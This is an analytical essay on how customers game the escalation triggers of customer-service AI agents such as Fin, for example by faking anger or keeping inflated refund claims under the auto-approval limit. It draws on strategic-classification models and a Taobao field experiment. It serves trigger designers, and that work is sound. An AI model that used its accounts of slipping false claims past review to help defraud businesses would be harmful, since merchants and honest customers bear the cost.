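# How users game the escalation triggers of AI agents, and which designs resist it

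## What escalation triggers are and how users come to know them

An AI agent that serves the public settles some cases itself and passes others to a human, who then decides the case or takes over the conversation. This handover is called an escalation, and the condition that causes it is an escalation trigger. Examples include a customer asking for a person, sounding angry, or wanting a refund above a set amount. Firms rely on triggers because they cannot afford to have staff read every conversation and do not trust the agent with every decision.

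A trigger works only while what it observes correlates with what the firm cares about, and users can change the first without changing the second. For example, a calm customer can act angry to reach a person, and a customer with a doubtful claim can keep it below the amount that staff would review. Strategic classification, a field between economics and computer science, studies decision rules whose subjects change their observable features to get the decision they want. Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from customer service, with some from medicine, where triage systems sort patients by urgency.

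### What the agent decides and what it hands over

A customer service agent is a language model with access to a company's records and permission to change some of them. Fin, an agent that businesses use to serve their customers, is a useful example because its maker documents it in detail. The maker, also named Fin, traded as Intercom until May 2026 and has belonged to Salesforce since September 2026. The company reports that the agent resolves over 2 million conversations a week, with an average resolution rate of 76%. The descriptions of how the agent escalates also come from the company.

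Each business decides what the agent may do on its own. In a sample procedure that Fin offers for refunds on damaged goods, the agent asks for the order number, retrieves the order, checks that it is within the return window and asks for a description or photograph of the damage. If the agent confirms the damage and the refund is below a limit ($100 in the example), it issues the refund. Above the limit, it collects the same information and hands the case to a human. In other sample procedures, the agent reverses an obvious duplicate charge but sends a complicated dispute to staff, or escalates with a security flag when a customer fails an identity check too many times.

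Fin's training course *The 4 building blocks of AI-first escalation* gives the example of a customer who wants to cancel a subscription. Following the business's written guidance, the agent asks a clarifying question. It labels the conversation as a cancellation and the customer as frustrated. A rule that combines the two labels then triggers a workflow, which assigns the conversation to the retention team with its own response deadline and the whole exchange attached. A separate model decides when to escalate. According to Fin, it uses the conversation so far and the business's guidelines, and it logs a reason such as anger, a request or a matching guideline.

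### The common triggers, and what firms publish about them

Seven triggers recur in the documentation of these products:

- A request for a person. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, a built-in "Escalate" routine starts when the customer's message matches a request to talk to an agent.
- Detected anger. A business using Fin can escalate every conversation whose sentiment the agent labels negative.
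- Keywords. One of Fin's examples escalates when the customer mentions a competitor.
- Repeated questions or failures. Microsoft's *Configure the system fallback topic* describes a default under which an agent that cannot work out what the customer wants asks for a rephrasing no more than twice and then escalates.
- Topic. Bug reports, suspected fraud or questions about medical dosing go to staff whatever the customer's mood.
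- Order or refund value. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* counts large refunds among the high-risk actions that a human should oversee until the agent has proved reliable.
- Low confidence. Confidence is the agent's estimate of the probability that its own answer or action is correct. Fin's workflows can send a conversation down a different path depending on whether confidence is high.

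Anyone can read Fin's default escalation triggers on its public help page for administrators. The agent escalates at once when a customer clearly asks for a human. It offers a choice between a human and carrying on, only once per conversation, when the customer shows frustration, asks how to contact support, repeats the same thing across three turns, or tries to reach a person straight after the agent's greeting. Businesses can add rules based on sentiment, type of issue, order total or customer status, and a rule that tells the agent to escalate overrides the default. An instruction *not* to escalate may fail when the customer clearly asks for a human. A customer who has read the page therefore knows that a plain request for a human is the strongest signal available, and that the business cannot reliably switch it off.

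The page does not reveal a particular shop's refund limit, but users can learn such details in other ways. Torrez's *Refund and Return Conversations* is a small retailer's set of instructions to Fin, published in the retailer's public help centre. It includes the list of cases that must go to a human, which mentions the refund limit but omits the figure. The agent can also reveal a rule in conversation, since its replies may explain why it is or is not escalating.

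Fin warns its customers that "broad or generic guidance can cause a sharp increase in escalations", with a matching fall in the share of cases the agent resolves. It adds that most people accept an offer of a human, even when the agent could have handled the problem, and it advises against telling the agent to escalate whenever a customer is upset, unless that is always the right outcome. The company gives no numbers for these claims. It also has a financial stake, because it charges $0.99 when the agent resolves an issue and nothing when a conversation simply passes to staff. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, because another condition for escalating can add cases to the human queue but not remove any. Users can also easily meet a broad condition, by accident or on purpose.

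### How users learn the rules that nobody published

The simplest way for users to learn an agent's triggers is trial and error. An agent replies in seconds, and a user whose attempt fails can usually just send another message. The journalist Amanda Caswell spent a week testing ten agents for *The 5 fastest ways to get past AI customer service chatbots* (Tom's Guide, June 2026). A plain request for a person worked on six of them. Falsely saying that she planned to stop being a customer got her to a human fastest. Pretending to have technical trouble worked only twice, and one company's system responded by ending the call. This was one customer's informal test, so the success rates mean little, but it shows how quickly an ordinary user can learn roughly what triggers escalation at several firms.

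Users also compare outcomes. Caswell noticed that a company's website chat often passed her to a person sooner than its app did. Two customers with similar complaints but different results can work out what made the difference. A refund limit is especially easy to find this way because claims above and below it get visibly different treatment.

Users then share what they find. The service GetHuman keeps a directory of direct numbers and known shortcuts for large companies, and ConsumerAffairs' *Stuck with an AI bot?* lists words that tend to trigger a transfer. ITPro's *So you introduced an AI chatbot for customers* reports a 2024 survey of 2,000 UK consumers by the software company ServiceNow, in which 77% had looked up ways round automated customer service and 49% had posted such advice online. PCR's *Majority of UK consumers ‘hacking’ customer service to avoid automated chatbots* (12 August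 2024) adds that 73% turn to friends and family for the same purpose. The 49% looks high, and neither article gives the wording of the question.

More recent surveys point the same way. In Twilio's survey of 7,652 online shoppers in 18 markets, conducted between 9 April and 1 May 2026, 78% said they had tried to bypass an AI agent to reach a human (*How to Scale Automation Without Losing Customer Confidence*). *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 US adults for Parloa, in which more than half had tried to get round a chatbot and 17% had resorted to swearing. ServiceNow, Twilio and Parloa all sell customer service technology, so each has a reason to emphasise the failings of other companies' automation. The surveys also measure how many people want to get past the agent, a much larger group than those who deceive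 it, and most of Twilio's 78% may simply have asked for a human.

### Gaming, seeking and avoiding

Users game a trigger when they change what it observes without changing the condition it is meant to detect. This definition follows *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), which distinguishes gaming from improvement. In both, a person responds to a rule and gets a different prediction from it, but only improvement makes the thing being predicted better. A customer who feigns anger changes only what the trigger observes, while one who finds a missing receipt and returns to the agent improves her case, because the agent can now settle it.

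If a firm treats a plain request for a person as a sign that the agent cannot cope, a customer who asks without needing to is gaming the trigger, though mildly. An honest request is not gaming if the trigger exists to detect that the customer *wants* a human. The law is moving towards this second reading in at least one place, California. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) describes a right to a human agent that takes effect there in January 2027.

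Users game an escalation trigger either by setting it off to reach a human (seeking) or by taking care not to set it off, to escape human review (avoiding). Who benefits from each depends on the trigger.

| Trigger | Who gains by seeking | Who gains by avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a person | Anyone who expects a better deal from staff | Hardly anyone; the user need only keep quiet |
| Detected anger | A calm customer who wants to skip the agent | An angry customer who fears that staff will look into the claim |
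| Keywords | A customer who wants a specialist or a retention offer | A customer whose story would alert a fraud or legal team |
| Repeated questions | A customer who has had a correct answer and dislikes it | A customer who keeps trying new versions until the agent agrees |
| Topic | A customer with a routine question who presents it as a serious one | A customer who presents a doubtful dispute as a routine error |
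| Order or refund value | A customer with a small claim who hopes for an exception to policy | A customer with a false or inflated claim who wants automatic payment |
| Low confidence | A customer who makes an easy case look confusing | A customer who makes a false claim look familiar |

The evidence that people act on the motives in the table is stronger for seeking escalation than for avoiding it. Seeking is well documented, partly because people boast about it. Fin's refund procedure shows what a dishonest customer could gain by avoiding escalation, but it isn't evidence that customers do so. Successful avoidance is also hard to observe, because when the agent pays a false claim, the records look like those of any other resolved case.

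### Needless and missed escalations

A trigger can cause a needless escalation, which sends a human a case the agent could have handled correctly, or a missed escalation, in which a case that needed a human does not reach one. Users who seek escalation tend to cause needless ones, and users who avoid it tend to cause missed ones, but both errors also occur without gaming. For *Unintended consequences of online consultations*, Turner, Morris and colleagues (2021) interviewed patients and staff at English general practices. A doctor at one practice called its automated triage tool "overly cautious". Because its threshold was wrong, the tool raised safeguarding alerts about people who had truthfully written in the middle of the night that they felt a bit low, and who did not even want an appointment.

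An escalation rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so Declan Ivory, Fin's vice-president of customer support, recommends that staff flag whether each handover needed a person. This identifies needless escalations but not missed ones, which staff see only if the customer comes back or someone reviews the conversations that the agent closed by itself.

### Four users

The designer has to consider whether a user's case needs a human and whether the user's behaviour truthfully shows this. These two questions separate users into four types.

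Some users need a human and ask for one directly. A good trigger serves them first, and they are the ones who suffer when a firm makes its triggers harder to set off. If Caswell's plain requests failed on four agents out of ten, these users have a reason to learn other ways of reaching a human.

The exaggerator also needs a human, but overstates his anger or the stakes to get one. Although he is gaming the trigger, the escalation is correct, and blocking him would result in a missed escalation.

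The pretender has a problem the agent could solve but invents a reason for a human to take it. In 2017 commissioners in north-west London dropped a planned pilot of an AI symptom checker from the company Babylon. According to Pulse's *Babylon GP appointment app raises fears of patients ‘gaming’ system*, focus groups had warned that some people would game it to get a doctor's appointment, and the officials concluded that it was unlikely to reduce demand. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* describes this happening in South Africa, where some patients had learned which complaints would move them up the triage scale. The doctor would notice during the consultation that the complaint and the score did not match, but usually found it easier to treat the patient than to argue. A human who recognises a pretender may well serve him anyway, so detection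 at that point does little to discourage the next attempt.

A trigger that reads only the conversation can't always distinguish the exaggerator from the pretender, because the two may send exactly the same message. Whether Caswell's false threat to leave makes her an exaggerator or a pretender depends on whether the agent could have fixed her problem, and the threat doesn't show that. Telling the two apart takes information from outside the conversation, such as the order history, or a signal that is harder for the pretender to send than for the exaggerator.

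The hider has a claim that a human should review, and he shapes it to avoid that review. Unlike the other three, he wants the agent to decide. His motive grows with the agent's authority, so he has a reason to disguise a claim when the agent can issue refunds on its own, but not when it can only answer questions. Whether he bothers depends on whether the potential gain is worth the trouble of the disguise. Models of strategic classification represent this trade-off explicitly.

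## Calculating how users will respond to a trigger

Designers can predict before release who will game a trigger, and set it accordingly, if they can estimate what users would gain by gaming it and what they would have to give up to do so. Most later work uses the form of this calculation introduced in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015).

### The model

The designer moves first and commits to a rule *f*, which gives every possible set of observable features either a favourable decision (+1) or an unfavourable one (−1). The user knows the rule. His real features are *x*, and he can present himself as *y* instead if he pays the manipulation cost *c*(*x*, *y*). His best response is the *y* that leaves him best off:

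Δ(*x*) = the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

A user gains 2 when the decision changes from −1 to +1. A user who would already get +1 has nothing to gain, so he changes nothing. Any other user finds the features that would earn +1 at the lowest cost, and adopts them only if that cost is less than 2.

The designer wants the decision to be correct for the user's original features, *x*. Her payoff is the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)), the decision based on the features the user presents, equals *h*(*x*), the correct decision. Gaming doesn't in itself reduce her payoff. A rule that makes every user exaggerate can still be perfectly accurate if the right users end up on each side of the threshold.

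Which outcome of an escalation trigger is "favourable" depends on the user. A user who wants escalation counts reaching a human as +1, while one who wants to avoid it counts the agent's automatic approval as +1.

The model assumes that users and the designer both know a lot. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) notes that most papers assume users know the rule and respond to it perfectly. They also assume the designer knows how much users gain from manipulation and how much it burdens them, and lacks only their original features. Podimata adds that real users seldom have full information about the rule. Some papers relax these assumptions by using secret or random rules, and others let the burden of manipulation differ between groups.

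### Why the cost function matters

The main positive result of Hardt and colleagues concerns costs that they call separable. In the simplest version every set of features has a price *g*, and a user who changes his features pays the difference, or nothing if the new ones are cheaper:

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*)}

Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a pupil's home to predict success. A family with 50 books that wants to look like a family with 100 has to buy 50 more, however it got the first 50.

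Under separable costs, everyone who games a rule aims for the lowest-cost features that it accepts, so two rules with the same lowest cost end up accepting the same people. The designer therefore only has to choose one number, the minimum cost that a user's features must have. Hardt and colleagues give an algorithm that finds this number from a sample of cases whose correct decisions are known. For each candidate minimum, the algorithm works out who would change their features to reach it and counts the resulting errors, then picks the candidate with the fewest. With enough cases, its accuracy comes as close as the designer likes to the best that any rule can achieve against gaming.

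This result is useful even to a designer who never runs the algorithm. Suppose a trigger escalates a conversation when the customer either supplies evidence of damage or sounds agitated. Sounding agitated is easier, so the demand for evidence deters nobody. The best achievable accuracy may also be low. If calm customers can sound angry with no effort, a threshold on detected anger cannot distinguish them from customers who are angry.

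Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for costs in general. No efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP, which would make many seemingly intractable problems easy. This holds even if the designer knows the correct decision for every member of the population, and even if the costs behave like distances. Their proof needs only two costs for switching between different sets of features, 1.5 and 2.5. Users gain 2 from being accepted, so they will switch at a cost of 1.5 but not 2.5. When the designer accepts a set of features, she therefore also lets in everyone who can switch to it for 1.5, whether or not they deserve it. She has to choose a combination of sets that lets in mostly deserving users, and the number of combinations grows very rapidly with the population. The result is about the worst case, and a designer with only a few possible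 thresholds can try them all.

In practice, it is also hard to predict what a user will do when the rule is complicated. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) notes that a formula gives the user's best response to a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. For most other classifiers, the best response jumps abruptly as the rule changes and is hard to compute. A refund limit is an easy case because the user only has to compare two amounts, but a language model that labels a conversation "frustrated" is a hard one because nobody can write down the easiest change of wording that would alter the label.

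The designer's estimate of the costs will also be somewhat wrong. Hardt and colleagues tested how much this matters on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to changing 15 features of a review. Removing a link costs a spammer revenue, for example, while changing the number of words costs him almost nothing. They then gave their algorithm a distorted version of these costs and simulated spammers who responded to the true ones. The algorithm still beat a standard classifier once there was even a small amount of gaming. Blending the two classifiers often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. Because the spammers' responses were simulated, the experiment did not test the assumption that people respond optimally.

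### An example with numbers

Suppose users' true need for a human is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and cases at 7 or above require one. The agent sees only the need each user presents. Every user gains 6 by reaching a human and loses 2 for each point of exaggeration, so a user can benefit from exaggerating by up to 3 points but no more.

If everyone is truthful, a threshold of 7 escalates exactly the 30% of cases that need a human. If everyone games, it escalates every user whose true need is at least 4, which is 60% of cases, and half of those don't need a human. The designer can restore accuracy by raising the threshold to 10, which is the true cut-off of 7 plus the 3 points by which users are willing to inflate their scores. Only users with a true need of 7 or more will then find the threshold worth reaching, so the trigger again escalates the correct 30%.

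The higher threshold shuts out the pretenders, but it turns nearly everyone with a real need into an exaggerator. A user whose need is 9 has to exaggerate by one point and loses 2 by doing so, and a user whose need is just over 7 loses almost the whole value of reaching a human. People who need a human lose 3 on average, half of what reaching one is worth to them, whereas they lost nothing at a threshold of 7.

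The higher threshold also misses users who need escalation but don't exaggerate. Suppose a share *g* of users game and the rest tell the truth, with both groups spread evenly over all levels of need. At a threshold of 7, the only errors are needless escalations of gaming users with a need between 4 and 7, which make up 0.3*g* of all cases. At 10, the only errors are missed escalations of truthful users with a need between 7 and 10, which make up 0.3(1 − *g*). Raising the threshold to 10 therefore reduces total error only if more than half of users game.

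A missed escalation is often worse than a needless one, because it may leave a customer with a serious problem that nobody handles, while a needless one wastes some staff time. If a missed escalation is three times as bad, the harm at a threshold of 10 becomes 0.9(1 − *g*), and the break-even share rises to 75%. In general, if a missed escalation is *w* times as bad as a needless one, raising the threshold reduces harm only when *g* exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*).

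| Share of users who game | Needless escalations at threshold 7 | Missed escalations at threshold 10 | Harm at threshold 10 if each missed case counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 90 |
| 25% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 67.5 |
| 50% | 15% | 15% | 45 |
| 75% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 22.5 |
| 100% | 30% | 0% | 0 |

*Percentages are of all cases. Harm is in needless escalations per 100 cases.*

Either 7 or 10 is at least as good as any threshold between them. Each step up removes a fixed number of needless escalations and adds a fixed number of missed ones, so the total rises or falls in a straight line. To choose between them, the designer has to know roughly how many users game the trigger, which the surveys of people who try to get past chatbots don't measure.

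*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that the designer can't find the right threshold by refitting it to recent cases when some users game perfectly and the others never do. Suppose half of users game in the example, and the designer eventually learns the true need in every case. At a threshold of 7, all the gaming users with a need between 4 and 7 present themselves as exactly 7. A threshold slightly above 7 would exclude them all, so she raises it, and they raise the need they present to match. She keeps raising it in small steps until, at about 8, it misses so many real needs that 7 fits the latest data better. She then returns to 7, and the cycle repeats.

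If every user gamed the trigger, the threshold would stop rising at about 8.5, with 15% of cases still escalated needlessly. Refitting would never reach the threshold of 10 that removes the errors, because the designer bases each new rule on how users behaved under the old one, without accounting for how they will respond to the change.

### Adding the option not to decide

So far the rule has had two outcomes. An agent that can approve a refund, refuse it or pass it to a human has three. Researchers call the third abstention, because the classifier makes no decision itself. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) added abstention to the model in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, and say they know of no earlier work that did.

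In their setup, the designer has a classifier that approves or refuses, and she chooses when to let its decision stand and when to abstain. She loses 1 for a wrong decision and *c* for an abstention, where *c* represents the work of manual review. The user gains 1 if the classifier approves him and the approval stands, and nothing otherwise. He also bears a manipulation cost that grows with how far he moves his features. He therefore moves to the nearest features that would get him an approval that stands, as long as the manipulation cost is at most 1.

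Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the option to abstain never hurts a designer who uses it optimally. She could choose never to abstain, and users would then respond exactly as they would if the option did not exist, so her best choice must be at least as good as having no option. The guarantee does not cover a designer who guesses the range in which to abstain.

They also prove that a designer who expects gaming should abstain at least as much as one whose users are all truthful, provided that the classifier ranks users correctly by their chance of qualifying. If she let the classifier approve some doubtful cases that she would otherwise send to a human, unqualified users could get approved more easily by posing as those cases. These users would be even less likely to qualify than the ones who honestly belonged there, and she already preferred not to decide about the honest ones.

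The size of the benefit is easiest to see in the case with a complete solution. Users' true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and a user qualifies if his true score is above zero. The cost of manipulation grows with the square of the distance a user moves his score, and *K* is the furthest he will move it. The designer abstains whenever the score she sees is less than *T* from zero.

If *K* = 1, *c* = 0.3 and there is no abstention, every user between −1 and 0 moves up to 0 and gets an approval he should not have. These users are a quarter of the population, so the designer's expected loss is 0.25. With abstention, her best choice is *T* = 1. An unqualified user would now have to move more than 1 to get an approval, which isn't worth it. The users between −1 and 0 stay where they are and go to a human, and the loss falls to 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Averaged over the whole population, the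 distance that unqualified users move falls from 0.125 to zero.

Manipulation still occurs, however, because qualified users between 0 and 1 now also fall within the abstention range and move up to 1 to escape it. Their average movement, calculated the same way, is also 0.125, so abstention has shifted all the effort from people who should not get an approval to people who should, much as the higher threshold did in the earlier example. In practice the shift is probably smaller, because an honest claimant whose case goes to a human usually gets the refund eventually and so has less reason to avoid review than the model implies.

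If the review cost *c* is above 0.5, sending a case to a human adds more to the designer's loss, on average, than deciding it by coin toss. Her best *T* then falls to *K*/2. With *K* = 1, her loss is 0.125, and some unqualified users again manipulate successfully.

When manipulation is easy, abstention can increase the total amount of it. With *K* = 3 and no abstention, all unqualified users move up to zero, an average distance of 1. With abstention and *c* below 0.5, the designer's best choice is *T* = 2, the top of the scale. Only the half of unqualified users between −1 and 0 can then profit from manipulation, but they move an average of 2.5. The average distance moved across the whole population rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The designer still gains, because she makes half as many wrong approvals. For a refund agent, the result could be fewer false claims, each backed by more elaborate evidence.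 Alkarmi and colleagues find that the increase can occur when *K* is above 2, and that abstention never reduces the average when *K* is above 4.

All of these results depend on the assumption that users gain nothing from abstention. That assumption fits users trying to avoid human review, but not users trying to reach a human, because abstention gives them what they want.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that users with *K* = 1 value only reaching a human, and that the designer abstains on scores between −1 and 1. Half of users are already in that range, and nearly all the rest can reach it by moving 1 or less, so nearly every case goes to a human, at a loss of 0.3. If she never abstained, these users would have no reason to manipulate, and in this simple case the classifier would make no errors. The option to abstain is still harmless, since she can decline to use it, but the advice to abstain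 at least as much under gaming no longer holds. A designer with many seekers may need to abstain less, and one who faces both seekers and hiders has to weigh the two groups against each other.

Users who want an approval can sometimes improve their case instead of manipulating their score. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who choose between manipulating, improving and doing nothing. Improvement takes more effort than manipulation but is likely to raise the score further. A firm that anticipates these choices sets a stricter threshold than one that ignores them, and more users then improve because manipulation alone is less likely to lift them above the threshold. This argument also applies only to users who want the agent's approval. For a user who wants to reach a human, the equivalent of improving would be to develop a more serious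 problem, which nobody wants.

### The objection that real users do not calculate

In all the models above, users work out their best response and carry it out exactly. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that this is a poor description of people. If it were accurate, scores would cluster at every threshold, with a gap just below it. In the 0-to-10 example with a threshold of 7, 30% of users would present a need of exactly 7 and nobody would present one between 4 and 7.

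Real data often lack the jump at the cut-off that the standard model predicts. American credit scores from 2003 formed a smooth curve, although lenders commonly used 620 as the cut-off for their best loans. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but only while teachers could adjust the marks of pupils who had narrowly failed. The jump disappeared after a grading reform in 2012, although pupils had as much reason to pass as before. Teachers had known the cut-off and could change a score by exactly the amount needed, but pupils lacked that control. The standard model should therefore predict responses to a refund limit better than responses to an anger detector, because customers can choose an amount to the penny but cannot control their tone as precisely.

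The assumption that users respond perfectly also pushes the designer towards harsh rules. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare it with a broad class of alternatives, in which users never put more effort into manipulation than a favourable decision is worth to them and never do worse when the threshold falls. Under mild conditions, perfect best response yields the highest optimal threshold in that class and the highest social burden, which is the average effort deserving people must make to get the right decision. A designer who is unsure how users behave and picks this standard model for convenience is therefore picking the one that places the most burden on deserving users.

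Their alternative is a noisy response, in which each user aims at a slightly mistaken version of the threshold, so some overshoot and others fall short. Users no longer pile up at the threshold, a designer who refits the rule has a stable stopping point, and the best threshold is lower.

An experiment suggests that people respond imperfectly even to a rule they can see. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, showed 100 people the true weights that an algorithm gave to parts of a college application. Participants advised an imaginary relative on how to divide ten hours between those parts to maximize the chance of acceptance. With two equally important parts, 21 of 27 found the best division. With two unequal parts, 5 of 24 did, and with four unequal parts, only 1 of 24. Most put too little time into the most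 important part and too much into the least important. The participants had nothing at stake, and people with money to gain might try harder, but users of an AI agent rarely see the weights.

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a designer can do worse when users misjudge a rule than when they are perfectly rational. This happens when many deserving users stop short of the threshold while undeserving ones overshoot it and are accepted. In customer service, a trigger that combines several signals with unequal weights may stop users who fake a need for a human, but it may also confuse customers who do need one and don't know which detail to mention.

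The most recent work, *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026), models users with three biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. People weigh losses, including effort, more heavily than equal gains. They judge their prospects from a rough sense of where they stand, and they overrate small chances. A designer who ignores these biases can guard against manipulation that never comes and reject deserving people, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence, or face more manipulation than she expected, which they call under-defence.

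Loss aversion alone changes the 0-to-10 example considerably. Lv and colleagues weight losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains by default. If effort feels that much worse, exaggerating by one point feels like a loss of 4.5 instead of 2, and users will exaggerate by only 1.33 points instead of 3. A threshold of 8.33 then restores accuracy. A designer who sets it at 10 misses everyone with a need between 7 and 8.67, which is more than half of those who need a human, even though every user games the trigger.

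Lv and colleagues tested their approach on six data sets, on subjects such as credit, diabetes and spam. A standard classifier, trained on the assumption that users are rational, lost 5 to 9 percentage points of accuracy when users were biased. Their own classifier was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the standard one with biased users, and between 3 points less and 1 point more accurate with rational users. However, they simulated the users with the same kinds of bias that their classifier assumes, so the experiment shows how much a designer gains by modelling the right biases, but not whether customers have them.

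A designer without such data can still compare the two mistakes she might make. If she sets the threshold at 10 and users move only 1.33 points, she misses 16.7% of all cases. If she sets it at 8.33 and users move the full 3 points, she needlessly escalates 16.7% of all cases. The two errors are equally frequent. She should therefore choose the lower threshold if a missed escalation is worse than a needless one and she has no reason to think either behaviour more likely.

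## Choosing triggers based on anger, wording and requests for a person

Firms can easily install triggers that respond to a customer's words, but customers can set them off just as easily. A stricter threshold deters customers who are pretending only if meeting it takes effort, and in a typed conversation it takes almost no effort to add an angry phrase, use a particular word or ask for a person. The designer therefore has to consider what customers gain from setting off such a trigger as well as how much effort it takes.

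### How software scores anger, and why it is cheap to fake

A sentiment detector turns wording into a label or a number. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer service on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform, and published the instructions they gave a language model for scoring the first message of a chat. A neutral or polite message scores 1, mild confusion or disappointment 2, clear annoyance 3, strong blame or an intention to complain 4, and insults or serious threats 5. The model must judge the overall tone instead of the harshest sentence, and score cautiously when a message is too short to judge. The researchers also scored customers' later messages on a five-point scale, which let them trace each customer's mood through the chat.

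Two research assistants scored 500 examples of each kind by hand. They agreed with the model on 91% of first messages and 87% of the later scores. Some disagreements arose because the model interpreted a message too literally. For example, it scored a question about a failed promotion as neutral because the message opened with a greeting, while the assistants knew that this problem usually annoys people.

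Agreement can be much lower. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study at the British bank NatWest, compared how experts and a language model rated conversations on yes-or-no criteria. They agreed 79% to 92% of the time on criteria such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers, on empathy and on whether the conversation might frustrate a customer.

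Perfect agreement with human readers would show only that the detector judges tone as people do, and neither can tell from the text whether the customer is really angry. A small change in wording can make a customer seem angrier. The experiments in *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease* (Glikson, Rees and colleagues, 2019) used two versions of the same complaint about a bank's commission. The stronger one had more exclamation marks, an indignant phrase and a demand for immediate action. Readers rated the customer's anger at an average of 4.41 out of 5 for the stronger version and 3.92 for the milder one.

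Anyone can change their tone or wording in seconds. A customer who wants a human doesn't need to control his tone precisely, because there is no penalty for sounding angrier than the trigger requires. An angry customer who prefers the agent can avoid the trigger just as easily by leaving the anger out of his messages.

### Single messages, several turns and plain requests

The simplest design escalates when one message contains a listed word or scores above a set level of anger. A user can fake either signal in one message, and once somebody posts a listed word online, others can copy it. The design also misses customers who describe a serious problem mildly, which is one way it can treat people unequally based on their writing style.

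A trigger can instead track sentiment over several turns and escalate only when it stays negative or gets worse. In principle, this makes extra work only for users who fake anger, because customers who are really angry would have sent several angry messages anyway. But the extra messages take little effort to type, so the main burden is the delay, which both groups face.

If an agent escalates whenever a user asks for a person, it doesn't have to guess how the user feels. This trigger screens out no pretenders, but it removes most of the reason to feign anger. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, people who game a rule do whatever satisfies it with the least effort. If asking politely is enough to reach a human, adding an anger trigger attracts no extra pretenders unless anger gets them something more, such as a place at the front of the queue, a specialist team or a better offer.

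The anger trigger then only has to find people who need a human but don't ask for one. It doesn't have to transfer them, because the agent can respond to signs of anger by offering a human or asking what has gone wrong.

### The Taobao experiment

The most detailed evidence on what happens after an anger trigger fires comes from a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran on Taobao from 15 to 31 August 2024, covering 680,676 chats. Alibaba gave 302 of the 647 customer service workers an AI agent that dealt with standard problems under their supervision, while the rest handled every chat themselves. Only 5.8% of all chats were about these standard problems.

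Two algorithms monitored the agent's chats with customers as they happened. The sentiment monitor checked for wording that suggested frustration or other negative emotions. The intention monitor checked whether what the customer wanted had shifted to something the agent couldn't handle. When either algorithm detected a high risk of failure, the system passed the chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over without an alert.

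Wang and colleagues paired 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that workers without the agent handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on factors including the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the worker's past performance. The table compares each group of chats with its matches.

| How the chat reached a worker | Share of the 11,069 chats | Duration | Customers who made contact again within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
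|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention monitor ("technical") | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Sentiment monitor ("emotional") | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.928 |
| Worker's own decision | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
| It did not; the agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

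*The durations are Wang and colleagues' reading of coefficients on a logarithmic scale. An exact conversion makes emotional escalations about 50% longer and the agent's own chats about 48% shorter.*

Technical escalations took more time, but service quality held up. After emotional escalations, customers were less satisfied and more of them had to come back. Workers also put in less effort, sending an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after technical escalations. A language model that scored the transcripts rated 44% of workers as proactive after emotional escalations and 57% after technical ones. It also rated workers lower on seeking information and offering solutions after emotional escalations, but their empathy was about the same.

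Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing. Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already very negative, and the researchers suggest that workers try less hard when a conversation looks beyond repair. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, and put in about as much effort as after a technical escalation. Waiting for several angry turns makes a trigger harder to fake, but the delay may also make the human's help less useful.

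The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the agent affected ratings overall. Alibaba assigned the agent to workers at random, but customers' anger was not randomized. The matching compares chats that began alike, but the emotional group contains only chats that later went wrong, while the human-handled group includes many that went smoothly. Some of the gap in ratings would remain even if every worker had made a full effort after taking over. The rating comparison also uses only 446 rated chats across both groups.

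One measure of effort, the worker's share of the exchanges, has a similar problem. Workers contributed 43% of the exchanges in chats with emotional escalations and 65% in those with technical ones. Wang and colleagues count the lower share as a sign of disengagement, but a worker who joins late will have a smaller share however hard he tries. The drop in messages and proactivity is better evidence because it covers only what workers did after they took over.

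### What the experiment implies about feigned anger

A customer deciding whether to feign anger weighs the help he would get from a human against the effort of pretending. The Taobao results suggest that this help is worth less if an anger trigger transfers him than if he is transferred because his problem is beyond the agent. The worker writes about a tenth less and is less likely to take the initiative, and the customer has usually waited longer.

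Slightly worse service is unlikely to deter many people from pretending to be angry, because pretending takes almost no effort and even a small benefit makes it worthwhile. Customers also don't see average ratings by type of escalation, so those who think anger works will try it whether or not they are right.

A customer whose problem seemed too complicated for the agent reached a worker earlier, and got more effort from that worker, than one who seemed angry. If customers did learn how the system worked, a firm that made its anger trigger harder to set off might find more of them making routine problems look unusual.

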